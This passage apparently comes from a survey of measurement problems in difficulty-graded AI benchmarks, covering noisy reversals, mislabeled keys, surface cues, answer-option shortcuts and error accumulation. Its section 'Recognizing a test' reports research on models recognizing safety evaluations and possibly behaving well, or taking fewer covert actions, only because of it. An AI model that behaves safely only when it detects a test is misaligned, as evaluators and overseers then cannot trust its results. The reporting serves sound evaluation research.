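If a model solves an easy item 95% of the time and a hard one 80% of the time, then in a single run of each, it has a 4% chance of failing the easy one and solving the hard one. A suite with 500 such pairs would show about 20 reversals, and a different 20 or so in the next run. A model can also solve a hard item by luck. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined four models on questions that they mostly got wrong. In 69 cases a model took different actions from one run to the next, and in 27 of those it reached the right answer at least once. An evaluator who saw only the lucky run would credit the model with solving a hard item.

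A few extra runs will expose most accidents of this kind, but showing that a particular easy item is really harder for the model can take many more. If the true success rates are 90% and 95%, each item needs about 220 runs before the difference reaches two standard errors. Yang and colleagues considered counting the pairs in which the hard item had the lower success rate, but decided against it because close pairs needed too many runs.

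Random variation makes it harder to see where a model starts to fail, but the suite is still usable because you can find that point by averaging over many items and runs.

### Faulty items

If the reversal persists across repeated runs, the evaluator can check whether other models show it too. The cause is probably in the model if only one shows the reversal, but more likely in the items if most do. In that second case, the answer key is a good place to start checking.

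A strong model may answer an easy item correctly and be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong or incomplete. Van Noord and Voors curated their puzzles by hand to make sure each had a single answer, but still found seven with other acceptable answers when they reviewed the errors.

IRT can flag many faulty items automatically, because strong models tend to match a wrong key less often than weak ones do. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted the four-parameter curve twice. One fit set the upper limit $d$ to 1, so that a strong enough model always matches the key, and the other set it to 0, so that a strong enough model never does. They then compared how well the two curves fit:

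$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve makes the actual answers more probable. A positive $\Delta\ell$ means the actual answers look more like answers to a mislabeled item.

Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95% were mislabeled. Some errors came from automatic rules, such as one that marked a response as better because it met a formal requirement. Others were copied from older benchmarks. One response was labeled correct even though it claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

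The check behind the 95% figure was not fully independent. GPT-5.4 identified wrong keys by combining the judgments of several strong models, so most of the confirmation came from strong models, whose answers had also caused the items to be flagged. A correctly keyed item could also get a high value if it misleads strong models more than weak ones, so someone still has to read the flagged items. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 items mislabeled.

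An evaluator can correct or delete faulty items and keep the rest of the suite. Faulty items do more damage if they are concentrated at one level, because the model may then seem to have a limit there.

### Misread instructions

A model may have the skill an easier item requires but answer a different question from the one intended. In one ConsisEval problem, Jen pays $400 for supplies, and her tickets cost 50% more. The question is "How much does travel cost?" GPT-4 answered $600, the price of the tickets alone, but the answer key has $1,000, which includes the supplies. Yang and colleagues count this as a misinterpretation, although one could equally call the question ambiguous. The harder version uses the phrase "total travel expenses", and GPT-4 included the supplies when answering it.

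Asking a question in several ways usually shows whether the model misread it or lacks the skill. If GPT-4 answers $1,000 when asked for the total cost of tickets and supplies, it can evidently do the arithmetic. The suite can still be used to find gaps in skill if each item is worded in several ways. If the goal is to estimate how often the model will fail users, the misreadings should stay in the score, because users write ambiguous questions too.

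### A wrong difficulty order

Even ConsisEval's strict order doesn't always hold. In another pair, a beanstalk starts at 4 feet and doubles in height every day, and the easy question is how many days it takes to grow past a window 20 feet up. The answer key gives 3, but GPT-4 counted the starting day as day 1 and answered 4. In the harder version, Mark cuts the beanstalk "on the third day after planting it", and the model has to calculate what he earns from the part above the window. This version omits the step GPT-4 got wrong, because the wording makes clear how to count the days and the model no longer has to work out when the beanstalk passes the window.

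An order based on human difficulty can fail on a much larger scale. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people solved 96.1% of them on average, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%. If a suite put these puzzles on its easiest level and university physics on a higher one, strong models would constantly fail items on the easiest level while solving harder ones. The evaluator would learn mainly that the two levels test different things.

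The human order works fairly well for other tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between people's and models' accuracy on 160 items that ask for the most likely explanation. The human order can also suit some models but not others. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used deliberately obscured program code and found a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models and close to zero for models without reasoning training.

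If the items are in the wrong order, the individual results are still valid, but the level at which a model starts to fail no longer means anything. The evaluator can reorder the items by how well models do on them, which restores a usable scale but loses the original explanation of what makes an item hard.

### Memorized hard items

A model trained on a hard item and its answer may solve that item from memory and still fail the easier item paired with it. Yang and colleagues show that a leaked hard item lowers the consistency score on average, because it adds a success without improving the model's chance on the easy item. A leaked easy item raises the score. Their easy items come from public benchmarks, so they suspect that leaks made the models look more consistent than they are.

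The usual check is to change the numbers or names in the hard item and see whether the model still succeeds. Mislabeled items offer another check, since a model that keeps choosing the same wrong answers as the key probably isn't relying on skill. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a *reward model* that scores other models' responses, agreed with the key on 78% of the items flagged as mislabeled, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on those items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone can't show which.

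Replacing the leaked items with new versions makes the suite usable again. If most of a level's items have been public for years, the whole level needs replacing before a high score on it can count as evidence of skill.

### Surface cues in hard items

The hard item may also contain a cue that the easy one lacks. In one ConsisEval problem, four painters work 3/8 of each day for three weeks, and the solver must find how many hours each painter worked. GPT-4 correctly calculated 189 hours but then wrongly divided by four. In the harder version, the solver must find how much of a wage budget is left after paying all four painters, and GPT-4 correctly multiplied by four. A solver in the habit of using every number in a problem would do well on the harder version and badly on the easier one. One pair isn't enough to show that GPT-4 had this habit, but an evaluator could test for it by removing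 the number of painters from the easy problem and adding an irrelevant number to the hard one.

Cues can matter more as items get harder. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models with questions about sentences that have clauses nested inside each other and describe either plausible or implausible events. At the sixth level of complexity, turning on Claude's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on the easiest type of question by 48.9 points for implausible sentences, but by only 13.7 for plausible ones. Without reasoning, Claude had probably been relying on what usually happens in the world to answer questions about sentences it couldn't parse. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so this explanation doesn't apply to every model.

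More runs won't expose a cue, because the model will use it every time. Reordering the items by models' results won't help either, because the cue makes the hard item look easier than it is. If many items at a level share the cue, the suite will overestimate the model's limit, and the model's failures on easier items without the cue may be a better guide to its ability.

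## How surface cues produce correct answers on simple items

When surface cues are mostly in the easy items, a model that lacks the target skill can get the same results as one that partly has it.

Suppose a suite has four-option questions at three levels of difficulty. The model lacks the target skill, but it has learned that the right answer often repeats a word from the question. This cue points to the right answer in 80% of easy items, 40% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. On all other items, the model guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

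| Level | Right because of the cue | Right by luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 85% |
| Medium | 40% | 15% | 55% |
| Hard | 5% | 24% | 29% |

Most evaluators would conclude that this model has the simple form of the skill and loses it as the items get harder. A second model that really can solve 80%, 40% and 5% of the items, and guesses on the rest, would get the same three scores. Both follow the same formula:

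$$\text{score} = s + (1 - s) \times 0.25$$

For one model, $s$ is the share of items with a cue, and for the other, it is the share of items the model can solve. Correcting for lucky guesses gives 80%, 40% and 5% in both cases. More items written in the same way would make the scores more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two models. IRT wouldn't distinguish them either. With a guessing floor of 25%, it would place the three levels 1.4 units below the model's ability, 0.4 above it and 2.9 above it in both cases.

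The two models differ on the easy items that have no cue, where the first scores only 25%. But an evaluator who doesn't know about the cue has no reason to look at those items separately.

The example assumes that cues become rarer as items get harder. This is plausible when difficulty comes from the number of steps, because a model that relies on cues needs one at every step. If each step independently has an 80% chance of having a reliable cue, 51% of three-step problems have one at every step, compared with 17% of eight-step problems. The assumption may be false for other kinds of difficulty.

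### Where cues come from

Most cues arise by accident from the way people make test items. For example, the word "left" goes with subtraction because people who write word problems often describe someone eating, selling or giving away things.

The best-known study of such habits concerns natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers built SNLI, a large dataset for the task, by reading photo captions and writing three sentences for each: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. Without the caption, there is no way to work out whether a sentence follows from it, yet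 the classifier chose the right label for 67% of the items in SNLI and 53% of those in MultiNLI, a more varied dataset. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The workers' word choices revealed the labels. A quick way to contradict a caption about someone's activity is to write that the person is sleeping or that nobody is there, so "sleeping" and "nobody" became signs of a contradiction. To write a sentence that had to be true, workers often made the caption more general, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument".

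Multiple-choice questions can also have cues in the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question about which object could best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options and correctly picked the engine, because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen.

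Wrong options written by language models seem to make this worse. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options per question from four to ten, mostly by having GPT-4 Turbo write new wrong ones. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check benchmarks for flaws and found that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro. A test-taker can rule out an implausible option without knowing the answer.

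Templates are another source of surface cues, because a program that generates questions from them repeats the same patterns. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a test of this on benchmarks of visual understanding. Qwen2-7B, a small language model, was trained on the text of some questions and then answered others without the images. Training raised its score by 17.9 and 13.1 points on two benchmarks built from templates. On MMMU, which has more varied questions and asks for specialist knowledge, training helped little.

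bAbI also came from a program. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on versions of the bAbI tasks in which either the story or the question gave no useful information. With only the story to go on, a model still scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on some it matched a model that had both. This is less impressive on the tasks with yes/no answers, where a constant answer can score about 50%. On the others, it means that the simulation produced stories from which a model could often predict the answer before anyone had asked a question. A high score on such a task is weak evidence of the one skill that the task was supposed to isolate.

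The way an evaluator writes an item down can add a cue. Models usually receive the coloured grids of ARC and ConceptARC as digits, such as 0 for black, 1 for blue and 4 for yellow. The numbering is arbitrary, but digits, unlike colours, can be larger or smaller, odd or even, so a model may find a numerical pattern that the puzzle's designer never intended.

### Why a learner may prefer a cue

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on training examples. If an easily detected cue gives the right answer 90% of the time, the network can remove most of its errors by learning that cue. After that, only the remaining 10% of examples produce errors that could lead it to learn a better method, and it may be able to memorize those examples instead. This tendency to learn the simplest feature that works is called *simplicity bias*.

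In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that networks can rely on the easier of two cues and ignore the other. They joined pairs of pictures, with a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. A network could learn the classes from either half, but telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than telling a car from a truck. After training, the researchers shuffled the digits so that they no longer matched the classes, and accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance. Shuffling the vehicles instead made almost no difference, so the networks had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks.

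McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for the same tendency in language models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned to say that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs fit this rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. It fails on pairs like "the doctor was paid by the actor" and "the doctor paid the actor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

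The HANS test set has 30,000 pairs that target this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. BERT, one of the strongest language models of the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the rules gave the right answer, but its accuracy on the other pairs was no more than about 20% for any of the three rules.

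These networks learned from a single dataset, in which the cue had few exceptions. Current language models learn from far more varied text, which probably contains many more counterexamples to any one rule. So the old results make it plausible that a current model relies on cues, but they can't show how often it does.

### Answers without the question or the image

A modern version of Gururangan's experiment withholds the question and shows only the answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, and tested it on items it hadn't seen. The last column of the table corrects for guessing by giving the share of items the model would have to answer from cues to reach its score if it guessed on all the others. The 80%, 40% and 5%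 in the invented example measure the same thing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
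| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The benchmarks about everyday matters are at the top and the academic ones are below, which fits the assumption that easier items have more cues. But MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU and has more cues, presumably because of its model-written options. The number of cues may therefore depend more on how an item was produced than on how hard it is.

GoldenSwag also suggests that repairing a benchmark can leave surface cues in place. It is a subset of HellaSwag, with items removed partly because models could solve them without the question. The trained model still scored higher on GoldenSwag than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag.

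Chandak and colleagues trained their model to find whatever separates right options from wrong ones, so these scores show that the cues exist, but a model that sees the whole question may not use them. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Stronger models do well without such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave twelve models the answer options, but not the questions, for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, and all twelve scored well above chance. On ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the grid puzzles of the same name, GPT-5 scored 55.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Letting the models reason before answering raised the options-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

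The models' written reasoning suggests that surface cues don't explain all of these results. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On the science questions, their guesses matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when they got the answer right, but only 9% of the time when they got it wrong. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. If they hadn't, a model that works out what the question must have been and then answers it is using much of the knowledge that the item is meant to test.

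The *BenchMarker* audit counted an item as having a shortcut only if models solved it from the options alone and failed to reconstruct the question. Models could solve 83% of TruthfulQA items from the options alone, but only 6% met this definition. The actual share of items with shortcuts may lie between the two figures, because a model can reconstruct the question and still choose its answer for a shallow reason.

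Models can also answer many questions about images without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six visual benchmarks. Without the images, and without any hint that they were missing, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described details of the missing images. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse.

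The 70–80% includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, and a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of that by tossing a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

In that study, a small model kept similar shares of its accuracy on two benchmarks, 83% and 85%, but after the correction the shares were 27% and 66%. The same correction can be applied to Mirage. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of a set of five-option microscopy questions without the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy before the correction and 57% after it.

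Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Without the images, it must have used patterns in the text, including how common each finding is. It learned them from more than half a million training questions, though, so its score is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about the other models.

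Some benchmarks largely avoid surface cues. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 visual tasks, a model without the images passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mostly by guessing correctly between two possible answers. A few cues remained. One question asks what process created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing", and the model correctly inferred from this wording that it was a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris.

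### Right grids and wrong rules

Withholding part of an item shows that a model can answer without it. Beger and colleagues studied how models reach their answers when they have the complete item, by checking the rules that models stated alongside their answers to ConceptARC's 480 puzzles. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025.

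The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Some rules described the pattern the puzzle's author intended. Others worked on all the example grids but relied on a different pattern. The rest didn't fit the examples. For comparison, the researchers used grids and rules that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected from people. The table shows the results for models that received the grids as digits and could run Python code.

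| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 76% | 60% | 55% | 73% |
| *Rules behind the correct grids:* | | | | |
| Intended | 73% | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Fits the examples, but unintended | 21% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Doesn't fit the examples | 6% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Not classified | 0% | 0% | 1% | 19% |

About 27% of Gemini's and o3's rules were unintended or wrong, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is the least certain because another 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If those rules were like the others, the human figure would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini. That extreme is unlikely, but the gap between people and those two models could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

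In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them by size and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That is often true of a partly covered shape, but it is not what makes a shape the bottom one.

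These unintended rules are hardly simpler than the intended ones. One of o3's rules for picking out a repeated pattern had five steps and involved finding the shortest repeating unit in every row. If simplicity bias produces such rules, "simple" must mean simple for the model and the input format. When the input is a table of digits, sorting and counting are easy, but seeing an object in it is harder.

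Many of the unintended rules produced wrong grids and so did not raise the score. When o3 gave the intended rule, its grid was correct 96% of the time. When its rule fitted the examples but was unintended, its grid was correct only 55% of the time, because the pattern it relied on often did not hold in the test grid. If only correct grids with an intended rule are counted, o3 solved 55% of the puzzles and the other two models solved 44% each. People solved at least 54%, and up to 68% if all their unclassified rules were intended. So o3, which did slightly better than people on the ordinary score, could easily be behind them on this stricter count.

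The rules that models state are imperfect evidence of how they solved the puzzles. A model may state one rule and use another, although the stated rule matched the grid in 92–98% of the cases that the researchers could check. Classifying a rule also takes judgment, and pairs of researchers who worked independently agreed on 85% of a sample. When each model attempted the same 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times for only a little over half of the puzzles, even though the overall percentages were stable. An evaluator can use the results to estimate how often a model uses unintended rules, but not to determine which puzzles it understands.

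An unintended rule fits all the evidence the solver received, so it isn't a mistake in the usual sense, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge. It matters because ConceptARC tests for particular human concepts, and someone who reads a high score as evidence of those concepts will be wrong about a fair share of the answers.

With images instead of digits, the error ran in the opposite direction. The models solved far fewer puzzles, but stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

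| Puzzles given as images | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 29% | 6% | 7% |
| Intended rules | 40% | 24% | 14% |

The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object. Gemini described the right idea for about a quarter of the puzzles, but someone who saw only its 6% would conclude that it understood hardly any of them. The same 480 puzzles can overstate a model's grasp of the concepts in one format and understate it in another.

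The comparison with people has a weakness, because people saw coloured images while the models in the first table received digits. People given digits might also look for numerical patterns. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this. They add that their argument doesn't depend on it, because the unintended rules cast doubt on others' claims, based on scores in this same digit format, that AI models have humanlike abstraction. This is a good answer as far as those claims go, but it doesn't show that models would use more shortcuts than people under equal conditions.

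In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on puzzles from the original ARC with the digits replaced by symbols such as "?" and "&". Its accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC, it fell from 22% and 23% to 17% and 13%. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the model had depended on the digits in some way. It may have used numerical patterns or had more practice with grids in that format. Strings of punctuation could also be harder for a language model to read accurately. The drop alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

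### When cues decide which items are easy

Many suites rate an item's difficulty by how models answer it, using failure rates or item response theory (IRT). This makes the reasoning circular. When a surface cue helps models get an item right, the item is rated as easy. The models' high scores on easy items then seem to confirm both that the order is right and that the models have the basic skill.

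Surface cues can greatly lower a question's measured difficulty. Of the models with ability 0 on the Rasch scale, 12% will solve an open-ended question with a difficulty of 2. If an added cue leads 80% of the remaining models to the right answer, the success rate rises to 82%, and an analysis of these answers would put the question's difficulty at about −1.5. The question would then rank among the easy items in the suite instead of the hard ones, although solving it without the cue takes as much skill as before.

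If many items move this way, the easy level fills up with items that have cues. Sorting the items by other models' success would then be enough to produce the invented model's scores of 85%, 55% and 29%, even if simple items did not naturally have more cues.

An IRT model that estimates a guessing floor for each item can partly avoid this circularity. If the cue helps all models equally, its effect can appear as a very high floor, leaving the estimated difficulty at 2. But this requires answers from many models, including weak ones, and it fails if stronger models are also better at spotting the cue, because the item then looks like a good test of ability.

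Gururangan and colleagues' data show how the sorting might work in practice. They called an SNLI item "easy" if their classifier had found the right label without the caption, and "hard" if it hadn't. Three of the best models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 92–93% on the easy items and 69–73% on the hard ones. An evaluator who had ranked the items by these models' success would have put many of the items with cues on the lowest level. (Some of them may have been easy for other reasons as well.)

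Evidence from current models is mixed on whether shortcuts make questions easier. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that accuracy falls when researchers remove the questions that models can solve from the options alone. But the questions that met their stricter definition of a shortcut weren't easier overall. Ten models averaged 77% both on these questions and on the rest across twelve benchmarks. The models scored higher on the questions with shortcuts in SuperGPQA (53% against 47%) but much lower in TruthfulQA (60% against 78%).

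This doesn't rule out the circle, because the two groups contain different questions. A cue makes a question easier than it would otherwise be, but the question can still be harder than average. The strict definition also selects questions that models couldn't reconstruct from the options, and these may be unusual in other ways. Still, the result means that an evaluator can't assume the easiest items in a suite are the ones with cues.

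Measuring difficulty by counting steps avoids the circularity, because the count doesn't depend on anyone's answers. Human pass rates avoid it only partly, because people use surface cues too. Neither method removes the cues from the items.

### Recognizing a test

Safety evaluations often measure how a model tends to behave. An evaluator might put a model in charge of a fictional company's email and see whether it misuses a password it finds there. If the model behaves well, the evaluator wants to conclude that it would also behave well in a real company.

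Signs that a scenario is a test can act as a surface cue. For example, a company in the scenario may have an implausible name, or a password may be too easy to find. A model that recognizes these signs could behave well because of them and behave differently when they are missing. It would then pass without having the tendency the test is meant to measure.

Models are getting better at recognizing tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), AISI asked two versions of Claude, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the newer model mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated less often, 2.3% of the time compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only those remarks would suggest that the newer model was less aware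 of tests. The higher identification rate doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 had the thought during the interaction, though, since the question may have prompted it.

Whether recognition changes behaviour is disputed. The same paper cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models that say they are in a test often behave more safely. That is only a correlation, and it may also be easier to behave well in scenarios that look artificial. Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. Inserting or removing thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions.

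*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026), which found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, saying so has little effect on what they do. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect of recognizing a test therefore probably depends on the model and the scenario. Still, the same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because it seemed to recognize the evaluation.

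Ordering the scenarios by complexity could make the results harder to interpret, because short, simple scenarios are likely to be easier to recognize as tests than long, detailed ones. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of the simple scenarios and 60% of the detailed ones. It might have good intentions but lose track of them in complicated situations, or it might behave well mainly when it notices that someone is testing it. An evaluator who assumes the first explanation might try to fix the problem with more training on long tasks.

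## What happens to performance as tasks become more complex

Accuracy nearly always falls as tasks become more complex. The invented model that relied on surface cues did worse at each level because its cues ran out, but a model that never uses a cue can show the same decline. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
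|---|---|
| Cues no longer apply | The model also fails short tasks that lack the cues. |
| Errors accumulate | The error rate per step stays about the same, however long the task is. |
| The task exceeds a limit on output or memory | The model does well up to a certain length and badly beyond it, even if every step is easy. |
| Knowledge is missing | The model fails wherever a particular fact or method comes up, and improves when someone supplies it. |

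More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but it matters which is the main one. If small slips add up, the model has the skill but uses it a little unreliably, whereas a model that relied on surface cues never had the skill.

### How small errors add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the solver moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the $n-1$ disks back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

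Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and a single wrong move spoils the solution. Then

$$P(\text{solves } n \text{ disks}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Success at 99.9% per move | 97% | 94% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Success at 99% per move | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

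A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right solves the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with 8 disks and 36% of the time with 10. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99% accuracy per move, the success rate therefore falls from 73% with 5 disks to 8% with 8. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the model can't solve the puzzle with 8 disks, although it makes the 200th move as reliably as the first. Halving the error rate per move is enough for a model to handle one more disk about equally well.

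The predicted chance of an error-free solution depends heavily on whether accuracy is measured per token or per move. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) applies the same formula to tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a model would write 10,000 tokens without an error less than 0.005% of the time. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, which makes 10,000 tokens about the length of a 10-disk solution. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete that solution without an error 36% of the time.

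Assuming that every token is equally likely to be wrong is probably too pessimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025), a preprint by independent researchers, argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. In a list of Hanoi moves, for example, most of the brackets and commas carry hardly any risk of error.

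The error rate may also rise during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on later turns, and this happened with larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a task that allows corrections, a model that gets worse after each mistake will do much worse than the formula suggests. If one wrong move means failure, later errors can't lower the score further.

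### Familiar pieces of a computation

Two older studies made the case for cues and familiar patterns.

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues introduced SimpleLogic, a set of small logic problems. Each problem lists some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. The researchers trained BERT on problems generated by one program. BERT was almost perfect on new problems from that program but did much worse on problems generated in another way, although the same reasoning solves both. It had learned statistical features of the problems, such as that a statement is more likely to follow when the problem contains more rules. The researchers also showed that a network of BERT's design could in principle solve all the problems correctly.

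In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT models of the time on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The models did well on small versions and failed as the problems grew. Their explanation was that a model that has seen many similar calculations in training can match and reproduce familiar parts of them without carrying out the whole procedure.

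In 347 × 268 = 92,996, the last digit must be 6 because 7 × 8 = 56, and a rough estimate from the leading digits gives a first digit of 9. A model can get both digits right from patterns it has seen thousands of times. The middle digits depend on all the partial products and carries, and there are too many combinations for the model to have seen them all. With small numbers, familiar patterns may cover the entire calculation, so the model looks as if it can multiply.

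Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate over many steps. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by length alone, because a longer calculation has both more steps and more unfamiliar pieces. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) returns to the list problem, in which the solver picks numbers with the largest possible sum without picking two neighbours. (From 3, 2, 5, 10, 7, the best choice is 3, 5 and 7.) The prompt included a detailed procedure, so failures couldn't be due simply to lacking the method. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, along the curve predicted by the paper's model of accumulating errors. Accumulation is therefore a good explanation for the models in that test, but not necessarily for the 2023 models, which may have relied more heavily on familiar pieces.

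### The Illusion of Thinking

In the best-known experiments on complexity and failure, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on problems whose difficulty they could control. They distrusted the usual math benchmarks, partly because models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while people did better. One possible reason is that the older problems were in the models' training data.

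The models had to solve four puzzles, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one.

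"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a smaller version of R1, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. It also tested counterparts of two of these models without extended reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The table gives the approximate size at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on three of the puzzles.

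| Puzzle | Moves needed for size $n$ | Size at collapse | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n - 1$ | 7–8 disks | 127–255 |
| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | no simple formula | 3 pairs | 11 |

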